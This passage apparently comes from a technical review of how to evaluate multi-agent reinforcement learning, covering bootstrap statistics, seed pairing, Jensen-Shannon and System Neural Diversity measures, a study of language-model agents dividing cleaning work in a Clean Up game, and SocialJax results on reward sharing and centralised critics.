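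They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With four environments and ten runs in each, it averages the middle 20 of 40 scores. The uncertainty around it comes from a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each environment, draw ten runs at random from its ten, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the IQM of the 40 scores drawn.
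3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three. They also recommend reporting the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task, and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each level. A comparison of two arms should use an interval on the difference between them, because the arms can differ even when their separate intervals overlap.

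Bootstrap resampling works less well for a single environment with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises using the bootstrap by default and switching to Student's t interval, which needs fewer runs, if the distribution of scores is suitable. In games that depend on cooperation it often isn't, because the agents learn to cooperate in some runs and never do in others, so it helps to plot every run.

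Comparing every pair of the six arms takes 15 comparisons. If these were independent and the arms did not differ, there would be a 54% chance of at least one 95% interval showing a false difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which would require 99.67% intervals here. Choosing a few comparisons in advance, such as the critic's effect within each row, would require a milder correction.

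### A protocol, and newer advice on seeds

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, surveyed 75 papers on cooperative agents and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. For algorithms such as PPO, their protocol sets a default of 20 million environment steps and ten training runs, with 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps. After training, the best joint policy found during the run is evaluated for 320 episodes. The protocol rescales returns so that the best algorithm on a task scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then combines the tasks using the interquartile mean (IQM).

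They also showed how much the choice of tasks matters. Using published data from 14 StarCraft maps, they confirmed that the algorithm QMIX beat VDN. When they kept only six maps, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster.

The protocol assumes that a team has a single return. If agents have individual rewards, the experimenter should also report each agent's return, since a high total can hide the fact that one agent cleans while the others eat. Averaging over environments is also risky, because separate networks may win where the reward favours acting differently and lose where it doesn't, and the two results could cancel out. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* argues against aggregate results in general, because the best settings and the rankings vary from one environment to another. The experimenter should therefore report the result for each environment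 first, with the aggregate as a supplement.

A newer suggestion is to run every arm on the same seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, considers the difference between two arms after $n$ seeds each. If both arms have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their results on the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}(1-\rho).$$

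Pairing runs whose results have a correlation of 0.9 gives the same precision as ten times as many independent runs. Sharma tested pairing on a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the basic income changed wealth inequality by an estimated −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the runs were treated as independent.

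Pairing runs by seed will probably help less when the arms start from different weights. Two arms that differ only in the critic can start from the same policy, but one shared network and seven separate networks can't have the same initial weights, so their results on a given seed may be almost unrelated. Pairing then gains little, and it makes the estimate less precise if the results are negatively correlated.

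Running more evaluation episodes doesn't make up for having too few training runs. *TANDEM* (2026) compares one trained policy per method on 100 worlds kept out of training. This comparison can show that one trained policy beats another, but a different training seed might reverse the order, and *TANDEM* limits its conclusions accordingly. Its separation of training, validation and test worlds is worth copying.

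### A worked example: football with two critics

The comparison of IPPO and MAPPO in *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated football environment, comes close to isolating the effect of the critic. Both methods use one recurrent policy network for all players, with agent IDs, a common reward and the same optimisation settings. IPPO's critic receives the same input as the player, while MAPPO's receives the coach's view of the ball and all 22 players.

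In full matches against a scripted team, the average goal difference after 30 million steps was −12.83 ± 3.68 for MAPPO and −12.71 ± 2.71 for IPPO. Players that chose at random from the allowed actions averaged −19.47. With three seeds per method, Student's t method gives a 95% interval for the difference between the critics of about nine goals either way. That is more than either method gained over random play, so the experiment can't establish that the critics are equally good.

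The coach's view gives MAPPO's critic more information about the field, but it leaves out some things that the local critic receives, such as the player's ID and whether that player can kick the ball.

The shorter drills show how much the result depends on the other settings. In Support Option, several attackers must cooperate to score, and both methods trained with two copies of the game. Qin and colleagues varied two aids, a bonus for moving the ball into more promising positions and a mask that blocks unavailable actions and forces a shot when one is possible. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a goal.

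| Aids | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and mask | 0.71 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.09 |
| Mask only | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| Bonus only | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.83 ± 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The critics look equivalent when both aids are used, but the local critic performs far better when only one is. In the Passing Lane drill, MAPPO trained with one copy of the game and IPPO usually with four, so the amount of data per update also differed. Qin and colleagues did not run a common hyperparameter search, so some of these gaps may come from tuning.

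They also evaluated the trained policies by always taking the most probable action. In full matches this made players drift in one or two directions, whereas sampling actions during training had roughly kept the team's formation. Shared networks without agent IDs are especially vulnerable to this problem, because random sampling may be the only thing that makes two agents with the same input act differently. Evaluating every arm of the comparison with both sampled and most probable actions shows how much this choice affects the results.

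### Whether the environment needs observations at all

An environment that agents can solve without observing it is a poor test of critics. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained StarCraft policies that received only the time step and the agent ID. With MAPPO, these policies did as well as ordinary ones on several maps, because the battles started the same way each time and varied little. On the 27 v. 30 Marines map they won often, but much less often than policies that received observations.

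If a fixed sequence of actions wins, information hidden from the agents hardly matters, and a critic that sees it helps little. But blind policies failed on Corridor and the two other hard maps where local and centralised critics had finished within a few points of each other in 2022, so memorised sequences can't explain those results.

Ellis and colleagues' new benchmark randomises the units and their starting positions. It also has a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that agents learning together can settle on conventions that make little use of their observations and fail with partners who don't adapt.

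This is easy to fix by training one more arm, whose policy receives only the time step and the agent ID, and comparing its results with those of the other arms. It should do badly in Coop Mining, because the ore appears at random. In Clean Up it might do better than expected, since an agent that always walks to the river and cleans needs to see very little.

### Faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows |
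|---|---|
| The reward changes along with the critic | The configuration files give IPPO individual rewards and MAPPO a common one, and the MAPPO agents do more unpaid work such as cleaning |
| Sharing changes along with the critic | IPPO has separate networks and MAPPO a shared one, with no arm in between |
| Only one arm was tuned | One method has a search range and the others have "default" settings, or an arm's best value lies at the edge of its range |
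| Data per update differs | The arms use different numbers of environment copies or different rollout lengths |
| Separate networks are too small | The team's total parameter count matches, but each separate network is much narrower |
| Training stopped too early | The curve of the slower arm is still rising at the end |
| There is a single training seed | The error bars come from evaluation episodes, or there are none |
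| The tasks were selected afterwards | A few maps from a larger set appear, without a reason for the choice |
| The environment is too easy | Every arm scores close to the maximum |
| Observations are unnecessary | A policy that receives only the time step and agent ID scores almost as well |

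## Measuring how differently the agents act

Two methods can earn the same return with teams that behave very differently, so a comparison should report how much the agents differ as well as their returns. Agents can differ in what they do over a whole episode, such as how much they clean or mine gold, and in how they would act if they saw exactly the same thing. The second difference depends only on their policies, while the first is also influenced by their surroundings.

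### Overall frequencies and choices in the same situation

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart probability distributions are, can answer both questions. It builds on entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$, which is 0 bits for an agent that always picks the same action and 1 bit for an agent that picks between two actions with equal probability. For $N$ agents with action distributions $P_1, \dots, P_N$, the JSD is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the entropies:

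$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,\dots,P_N) = H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N P_i\Big) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(P_i).$$

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains the two-distribution case as a guessing problem. Someone picks one of the distributions at random and draws a single action from it. The JSD is how much that action reduces your uncertainty about which distribution it came from. Identical distributions score 0, and two agents that never pick the same action score 1 bit. With $N$ agents, the maximum is $\log_2 N$ bits.

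Suppose two miners follow the same rule, "mine what is beside you", in a simplified game where one miner can collect any ore alone. The ore is 80% iron and 20% gold in the first miner's area and the reverse in the second's, so their choices split 80/20 and 20/80. The average distribution is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each miner's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The JSD is $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits, although the two policies are identical.

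Agents can also have the same overall action frequencies but act differently in each situation. In Clean Up, suppose that agent 1 cleans whenever another agent is in view and picks apples when it is alone, while agent 2 does the reverse. If each agent is alone half the time, each spends half its time cleaning, and the JSD of their overall frequencies is 0. But in each situation one agent always cleans and the other always picks apples, so the JSD within each situation is 1 bit.

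The formula that Mieczkowski and colleagues use for an agent's overall frequencies shows where the two answers come apart:

$$P_i(a) = \sum_s d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Here $d_i(s)$ is the share of its time that agent $i$ spends in situation $s$. The miners differ in $d$ and the Clean Up agents differ in $\pi$. If all agents had the same $d$, the JSD of their overall action frequencies could not exceed the average JSD within situations, so a higher overall value means that the agents divide their time differently among situations.

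We can also compute the JSD over pairs of situation and action, which separates the two sources exactly:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(s,a) = \mathrm{JSD}(s) + \sum_s \bar d(s)\,\mathrm{JSD}_s(a).$$

The first term compares how often the agents meet each situation, and the second compares what they do there. Here $\bar d(s)$ is the agents' average share of time in $s$, and each agent counts in proportion to its visits to $s$. The sum is $0.28 + 0$ for the miners and $0 + 1$ for the Clean Up agents. A situation that only one agent meets adds nothing to the second term, since there is no other agent's behaviour to compare.

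A shared network without agent IDs always scores 0 on the comparison within situations, even when its agents do very different jobs. If the network receives an ID, the experimenter can make the comparison by feeding it the same observation with each ID in turn. Agents with memory must also be given the same history.

### A state-by-state measure for a population

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a state-by-state JSD to check whether eight simulated cooks had different habits. They were training an agent to cook with unfamiliar people in Overcooked, and wanted it to practise with varied partners. Their procedure has three steps:

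1. Let each of the $N$ partners play with a copy of itself, and pool all the recorded games into a set $\mathcal D$.
2. Replay these games through every partner's policy, and average each policy's action probabilities at every distinct state.
3. Compute the JSD of the partners' distributions at each state, and average over the states.

As a formula, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s),\dots,\pi_N(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

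where the average runs over the states $s$ in $\mathcal D$. If four of eight partners always turn left in some state and the other four always move up, that state contributes 1 bit. If only one of the eight moves up, it contributes 0.54 bits.

Zhang and colleagues also reported the lowest JSD between any pair, because an average can hide two nearly identical partners. The table gives the population JSD averaged over five kitchens and the lowest JSD for any pair in any kitchen.

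| How the partners trained | Population JSD | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Across many generated kitchens (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| In one kitchen, with different seeds and stages of training (FCP) | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| With a bonus for the entropy of the population (MEP) | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| With an objective that pushes partners towards different conventions (CoMeDi) | 0.429 | 0.079 |

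The two methods that aim for diversity had the highest population scores but sometimes produced pairs of very similar partners. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods settle on a few conventions. That fits MEP, which had two almost identical partners in one kitchen. It fits CoMeDi less well, since CoMeDi's closest pair was further apart than any other method's in three of the five kitchens. The scores are best compared with each other, because Zhang and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm and the values may not be in bits.

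These partners come from separate training runs, but the same formula works for agents in one team. Within a team, the closest pair's score has to be interpreted differently. A team with three cleaners and four harvesters will have pairs that score 0, and that may be the right division of labour.

### System Neural Diversity

JSD treats any two different actions as equally far apart. For a robot that chooses a velocity, it matters whether two choices differ by a little or a lot. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, therefore defined a measure, SND, that takes the size of the difference into account. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

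$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|\,n}\sum_{\mathbf o^t\in\mathcal B}\sum_{k=1}^n W_2\big(\pi_i(o^t_k),\,\pi_j(o^t_k)\big),$$

and SND is its average over all pairs of the $n$ agents:

$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

The set $\mathcal B$ contains recorded steps, and $o^t_k$ is what agent $k$ observed at step $t$. Both policies therefore process every agent's observations. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions over a single action, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, $W_2$ equals $\sqrt{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 + (\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2}$.

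Bettini and colleagues chose this distance partly because trained policies often become nearly deterministic. As their standard deviations shrink towards 0, $W_2$ approaches the difference between the means, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, grows without limit.

In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, four agents row a boat, two on each side, and each applies a force between −1 and 1. To turn the boat, agents on opposite sides must push as differently as possible, a distance of 2, and agents on the same side must push alike. Of the six pairs, four are at distance 2 and two at distance 0, so the ideal SND is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The team earned the best reward when its SND was forced to this value in training, and did worse when it was forced to 0.5 or 2.

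SND does not change if more agents join at the same distance from everyone else, and it falls if newcomers copy existing behaviours. If $n$ agents form $n_c$ equal groups at distance $x$ from each other, it equals

$$x\,\frac{n(n_c-1)}{n_c(n-1)}.$$

In a navigation task with two goals, teams of two, four, six and eight agents scored 1.49, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.81. With $x = 1.49$, the formula gives 0.99, 0.89 and 0.85 for the three larger teams, close to the trained agents' scores.

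For grid games such as Coop Mining, however, $W_2$ is a poor choice if it relies on the numbering of the actions, because the numbers are only labels. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five actions. Agent A always picks action 1, agent B always picks action 4 and agent C always picks action 5. The Wasserstein distance is 3 between A and B but 1 between B and C.

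*Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) suggests replacing $W_2$ with total variation or the square root of the JSD when actions are discrete. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The square root of the JSD, unlike the JSD itself, satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two agents is at most the sum of their distances from a third.

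The two team-level measures can rank teams differently. The next table describes a team of seven agents. Agents with the same role always act alike, and agents with different roles pick different actions in every situation.

| Team of seven | SND with total variation | Population JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alike | 0 | 0 bits |
| One cleaner, six harvesters | 0.29 | 0.59 bits |
| Three cleaners, four harvesters | 0.57 | 0.99 bits |
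| Seven different roles | 1 | 2.81 bits |

A team divided cleanly into two roles scores only 0.57 on SND, because nine of the 21 pairs of agents share a role. JSD grows with the number of distinct behaviours, so it is harder to compare between teams of different sizes.

If separate networks end up with an SND near 0, Bettini and colleagues recommend a shared network in later experiments. A low score does not prove that the policies are equal, which requires a separate test. Related measures, such as role diversity and heterogeneity distance, are used mainly to decide which agents should share weights.

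### Which situations to compare

The situations in which agents are compared can change the score as much as the choice of formula. Bettini and colleagues take these situations from recorded play, because a network's output can be meaningless for observations that never came up in training. They use several rollouts because a single one may visit an unusual set of situations. Hu and colleagues also use only observations that occur in the task, which may be a small fraction of all possible observations.

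But an agent may not have met every observation that occurs. Suppose one Clean Up agent always works at the river and another always stays in the orchard. Half the pooled observations then come from the river, where the orchard agent's network has had little or no training. Its actions there depend on its initial weights and on whatever carries over from the orchard. The score will count this as a difference in behaviour, even though it never affects a game.

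To check for this, the experimenter can compute the score on the whole pool and again on only the situations that both agents meet regularly, and report how much of the pool those shared situations cover. Exact observations rarely repeat in a large game, so the experimenter may need to group them by features, such as whether the agent is beside the river. If the score is much lower on the shared situations, much of the measured diversity comes from situations that at least one agent rarely meets.

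Conversely, a short but important difference can disappear in the average. Bettini and colleagues trained two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid link, to pass through a wall with one large and one small gap. Robots with a shared network never got through, because neither could observe its own size. Robots with separate networks did, but their SND fell during training because they needed to differ only at the start, when each lined up with the right gap, and learned to act alike afterwards. A plot of the score over the steps of an episode shows such moments better than a single average.

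Diversity can also persist after the reward for it has gone. In another task, two robots had to fly in formation, and one could shield the other from wind. The pair with separate networks had learned the shielding formation by the time the wind stopped. Their reward then returned to its level before the wind, but their SND stayed higher, and when the wind came back they were ready to use the best formation. The returns from the calm period alone would not have shown that the robots had kept this diversity.

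A comparison of training methods can score each team on its own recorded play or score all teams on the same pool of situations. Scores from each team's own play are the better main result, although a difference between methods may then come from the places the teams visited. The shared pool is a useful check, but it will include situations that some teams never reach.

### Randomness and small samples

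Entropy in the policies lowers the JSD even when agents have opposite preferences. Suppose that, in a given situation, agent 1 prefers cleaning and agent 2 prefers picking apples. The JSD is 0.03 bits if each takes its preferred action 60% of the time, and 0.71 bits if each does so 95% of the time. A rising JSD during training may therefore mean only that the policies are becoming less random, which happens with most PPO agents as they improve. A method with a larger entropy bonus will tend to have a lower JSD for the same reason.

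Taking the most probable action instead of sampling can exaggerate the difference between agents. Two agents that choose cleaning with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 are almost identical, with a JSD of about 0.0003 bits. If both always take their more probable action, the JSD becomes 1 bit. The JSD should be calculated using the same rule for choosing actions as the returns.

Policy entropy does not measure diversity between agents. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that added randomness may vary behaviour without making it meaningfully diverse. Seven agents that all pick uniformly among nine actions have the highest possible entropy but a JSD of 0.

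Estimating the probabilities from counts of actions creates a bias in the other direction. Two agents with identical policies will rarely produce identical counts, so their estimated JSD is almost always above 0. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) derives how large the effect is. For $B$ possible actions, with $m$ samples from one agent and $n$ from the other, the estimate for identical distributions approximately follows

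$$\frac18\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big)\chi^2_{B-1},$$

in units of the natural logarithm. The average of $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is $B-1$, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ converts the result to bits. With nine actions and 100 samples per agent, identical agents score about 0.029 bits on average. That matches the score of the two agents above with opposite 60% preferences. With 1,000 samples each, it falls to 0.003 bits.

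The bias is worst in the state-by-state measure, where each state may have only a handful of samples. The simplest solution is to read the probabilities directly from the policy networks, so that only the choice of states is random. Overall frequencies have to come from recorded play, where successive actions depend on each other, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent samples. The experimenter can split one agent's episodes into two halves and compute the JSD between them as a baseline. A difference between two agents should be clearly larger than this. *Bootstrap Methods* describes a correction that estimates the bias by resampling the data.

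### The cost with many agents

SND compares every pair of agents. This is easy with the 15 pairs in Coop Mining or the 21 in Clean Up, but a team of 100 has 4,950 pairs and a team of 500 has 124,750. Ray measured 15.5 seconds for one evaluation with 500 agents on a GPU, so tracking the score throughout training would add substantial computing time.

Ray's solution is to average over a random sample of pairs. Comparing a tenth of them cut the time for 500 agents to 1.6 seconds. During a PPO run with 100 separate networks, the sampled score followed the full one closely at every check. If no pair can be further apart than $D_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a sample of $m$ pairs has an error of at most

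$$D_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Measuring 495 of the 4,950 pairs with total variation gives an error of at most 0.06 with 95% probability, and the error in Ray's experiments was much smaller. When Ray chose pairs so that every agent appeared in the same number of them, the score from 2,250 of 124,750 pairs was within 0.13% of the score from all the pairs.

Ray also considers comparing only agents that interact, such as near neighbours. This measures local diversity and can be 0 even when distant agents behave quite differently, so it should have a different name from the full score.

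A sample of pairs can estimate the average distance but will probably miss the closest pair, which may be one among thousands. The population JSD requires only the entropy of each agent's policy and of the average policy in each state, so it needs no pairwise comparisons.

### Who does which job

Agents with different policies may still do the same work. *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) cautions that diverse behaviour alone does not establish distinct roles, and reports several measures instead of a single score. In resource games, the most direct additional measure is a count of what each agent collects or maintains.

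Raw actions are too fine-grained for this comparison, because most steps in a grid game are moves and turns. In their Overcooked study, Mieczkowski and colleagues converted the recorded play into seven events, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and then computed the JSD of the two cooks' event frequencies. The score is 1 if one cook fills the pots and the other serves, and 0 if both make whole soups in the same way. For Coop Mining, the events could be iron mined and gold mined, and for Clean Up, waste removed and apples eaten.

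Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, measure how widely a team shares one job. If agent $i$ does a share $s_i$ of the team's cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The measure is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when only one cleans. If three agents remove 40, 40 and 20 tiles and the other two remove none, it is $1/(0.16+0.16+0.04) \approx 2.8$.

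The effective number of cleaners can depend on the period over which we count the shares. Suppose two of seven agents split all the cleaning equally in each episode, so the effective number is 2 per episode. Over a hundred episodes, it is still 2 if the same two agents always clean, and the roles then belong to particular agents. It approaches 7 if starting positions are random and the two agents nearest the river clean each time. A shared network without IDs can usually produce only the second pattern.

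Shorter windows show whether agents take turns. If two agents swap cleaning and harvesting halfway through an episode, the effective number of cleaners is 2 over the whole episode but 1 in each half. SND can also miss differences when the policies themselves change. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which SND shows no difference between the policies although the behaviours differ throughout the rollout. The paper's agents receive new policy weights when an event, such as a door opening, changes the task. Its alternative measure averages $W_2$ over pairs of the behaviours in use, regardless of which agents hold them. PPO agents with fixed weights have no ready list of behaviours to compare, so counting jobs in windows is easier.

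#### When fewer agents clean

The number of cleaners can fall because the team has divided the work efficiently or because some agents have stopped contributing. *OpenSocialJax* shows how to tell these apart. In its version of Clean Up, five agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. The map and the hidden rules stay fixed for five trials of 400 steps. Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, each in teams of five copies, on three configurations of the game. Each agent's goal was to eat as many apples as possible itself. The models' weights did not change during play, but each agent improved by carrying a record of its discoveries and its own notes from one trial to the next.

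For nearly every model, the effective number of cleaners fell over the five trials. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the total amount of cleaning and the average return in the second and fifth trials. They started from the second because agents were still learning the tools in the first.

| Model | Total cleaning | Return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held or rose | Specialisation |
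| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, whose number of cleaners rose, apparently because its agents mastered the tools late.

The agents' notes support the distinction. In one GPT-6-Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without entering the river, while another cleared 49 tiles and ate no apples. The agents had the same weights, so the difference came from what each had seen and written down. An agent in this group of models concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agents saw only their own apple rewards, so they could easily credit a good trial to harvesting.

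The exact numbers may be unreliable because there are only three configurations per model and the measure counts only tiles that an agent clears completely. Dark waste needs two lightening steps before anyone can clear it, so an agent that only lightens waste for others doesn't count as a cleaner. A team in which some agents lighten waste and others clear it could therefore appear to have fewer cleaners than it does. Counting every useful shot would fix this undercount.

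Total cleaning also doesn't show which agents give up return to do it. Guo and colleagues put five different models into one team, and Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's, but Claude's return was far lower than in a team of its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. To see this, researchers need each agent's return, or a summary such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all returns are equal. Among the teams of identical models, Claude Opus 5.5's had the highest average return and one of the most even distributions of returns.

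## What published comparisons found in environments with several resources

Few studies compare these training methods in games with several resources, and most of them report returns without measuring how differently the agents act. SocialJax, the suite that contains Coop Mining and Clean Up, has the broadest comparison. Guo and colleagues trained agents on the same nine games using PPO with shared and separate networks, PPO with individual and common rewards, and MAPPO.

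### The nine games in SocialJax

| Game (agents) | What the agents collect, and where the conflict lies | Measure of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | Any coin pays its collector 1, but a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 | Coins collected in the agent's own colour |
| Harvest: Open (7) | Apples regrow faster when other apples are near, and never in an empty patch | Apples left on the map |
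| Harvest: Closed (7) | The same, in two rooms with one entrance each that an agent can defend | Apples left on the map |
| Harvest: Partnership (7) | The same, with two entrances per room, so that defence takes two agents | Apples left on the map |
| Clean Up (7) | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | River tiles cleaned |
| Coop Mining (6) | Iron for one miner, gold for two to four | Gold mined |
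| Mushrooms (5) | Four kinds of mushroom that benefit different agents | Blue mushrooms eaten |
| Gift Refinement (5) | Tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, at most twice | Tokens received as gifts |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" and "defect" tokens, whose mix decides the payoff when two agents meet | "Cooperate" tokens collected |

Mushrooms is the clearest example of resources that differ in who benefits. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. An orange one reduces every agent's reward by 0.2. Eating also freezes the agent while it digests, for 10 steps after a red mushroom, 15 after a green one and 20 after a blue one. Per step of digestion, the group therefore gets 0.15 from a blue mushroom, 0.13 from a green one and 0.10 from a red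 one. The eater gets nothing from blue, 0.03 from green and 0.10 from red, so its ranking is the reverse of the group's.

Guo and colleagues trained PPO with a local critic under individual rewards, common rewards and the reward exchange that falls between the two. They also trained MAPPO with a common reward, and VDN, which sums the agents' values. The last method, social value orientation (SVO), penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the others' average reward, expressed as an angle, differs from a target. A target of 0° is selfish and one of 90° is altruistic.

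### How much the reward alone changed

The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return for PPO with a local critic. Each column uses a different weight for teammates' rewards relative to an agent's own, where 0 means individual reward and 1 means common reward.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
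| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
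| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

Agents trained on a common reward earned higher returns than agents trained on individual rewards in all nine games, with the same algorithm and the same kind of critic. The smallest gain was 58%, in the Arena, and the largest was in Clean Up, where the return rose from zero to 970.

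However, the common reward was not always the best choice. In Clean Up, agents that valued their teammates' rewards half as much as their own earned 1,780, compared with 970 under the common reward. With seven agents, each then keeps a quarter of its reward and passes an eighth to each of the other six. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for an agent to tell which of its actions led to reward. In Coop Mining, valuing teammates' rewards a quarter as much as their own was enough, and higher ratios made no clear difference. In Gift Refinement, agents needed the full common reward.

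The SVO results follow the same pattern. As the target angle increased from 0° to 45° and then 90°, the return rose from 0.02 to 51 and then 1,411 in Clean Up, and from 210 to 416 and then 648 in Coop Mining.

### What MAPPO did differently

Guo and colleagues plot MAPPO's returns as curves, without a table of numbers, but they do give its scores on the measures of cooperation.

| Game | PPO, individual reward | PPO, common reward | MAPPO, common reward |
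|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 100.83 | 164.07 | 126.23 |
| Harvest: Open | 0.91 | 23.68 | 18.45 |
| Harvest: Closed | 1.71 | 17.57 | 18.57 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 1.42 | 17.75 | 15.56 |
| Clean Up | 9.28 | 109.54 | 133.99 |
| Coop Mining | 298.21 | 521.56 | 571.25 |
| Mushrooms | 4.07 | 19.55 | 22.96 |
| Gift Refinement | 0.03 | 28.37 | 20.24 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 58.65 | 73.67 | 119.63 |

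MAPPO agents cleaned 125 more river tiles than independent learners, but a common reward with a local critic accounts for 100 of those tiles (middle column). Comparing only the first and last columns could therefore give the centralised critic too much credit. In Coop Mining, the common reward added 223 to the gold score and the switch to MAPPO another 50.

Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO uses its centralised value function to encourage prosocial behaviour. A critic does not change the agents' goal, however, so any such encouragement more likely comes from the common reward.

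MAPPO scored higher than PPO with the same common reward in five games and lower in four. The largest gain was in the Arena (62%) and the largest loss was in Gift Refinement (29%). The scores come without standard deviations, so some of the smaller gaps, such as the 6% gap in Harvest: Closed, could be chance.

Guo and colleagues describe MAPPO's returns as strong in Clean Up and Mushrooms, but worse than those of PPO with a common reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. They also found its training less stable. They attribute this to its critic being harder to train because it takes in the observations of all the agents. That is plausible, because joined observations were also the least effective critic input in Yu and colleagues' StarCraft tests.

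#### Reading the cooperation scores

The Coins scores agree well with the returns. A coin of the wrong colour gives its collector 1 and takes 2 from the other agent, so it lowers the group's return by 1, and the group's return is the number of matching coins minus the number of mismatched ones. Under the common reward, agents collected 164 matching coins and had a return of 164, so they took almost no mismatched coins. Under the individual reward, they collected 101 matching coins and had a return of 39, which implies about 62 mismatched ones. Agents therefore picked up about 163 coins under either reward. If MAPPO's agents did too, their 126 matching coins imply about 37 mismatched ones and a return near 89, little more than half the 164 achieved with the local critic. Coins has only two agents, so a long critic input is unlikely to be the cause of MAPPO's lower score.

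In Clean Up, agents that cleaned more did not always collect more apples. Agents with the best reward exchange cleaned 107 tiles and earned 1,780, while those with the common reward cleaned 110 and earned 970. So the fact that MAPPO cleaned 134 tiles does not by itself prove that its return was higher.

Guo and colleagues point out a different weakness in the Harvest measure. Agents that never pick apples leave the most on the map, so a high score can go with a low return.

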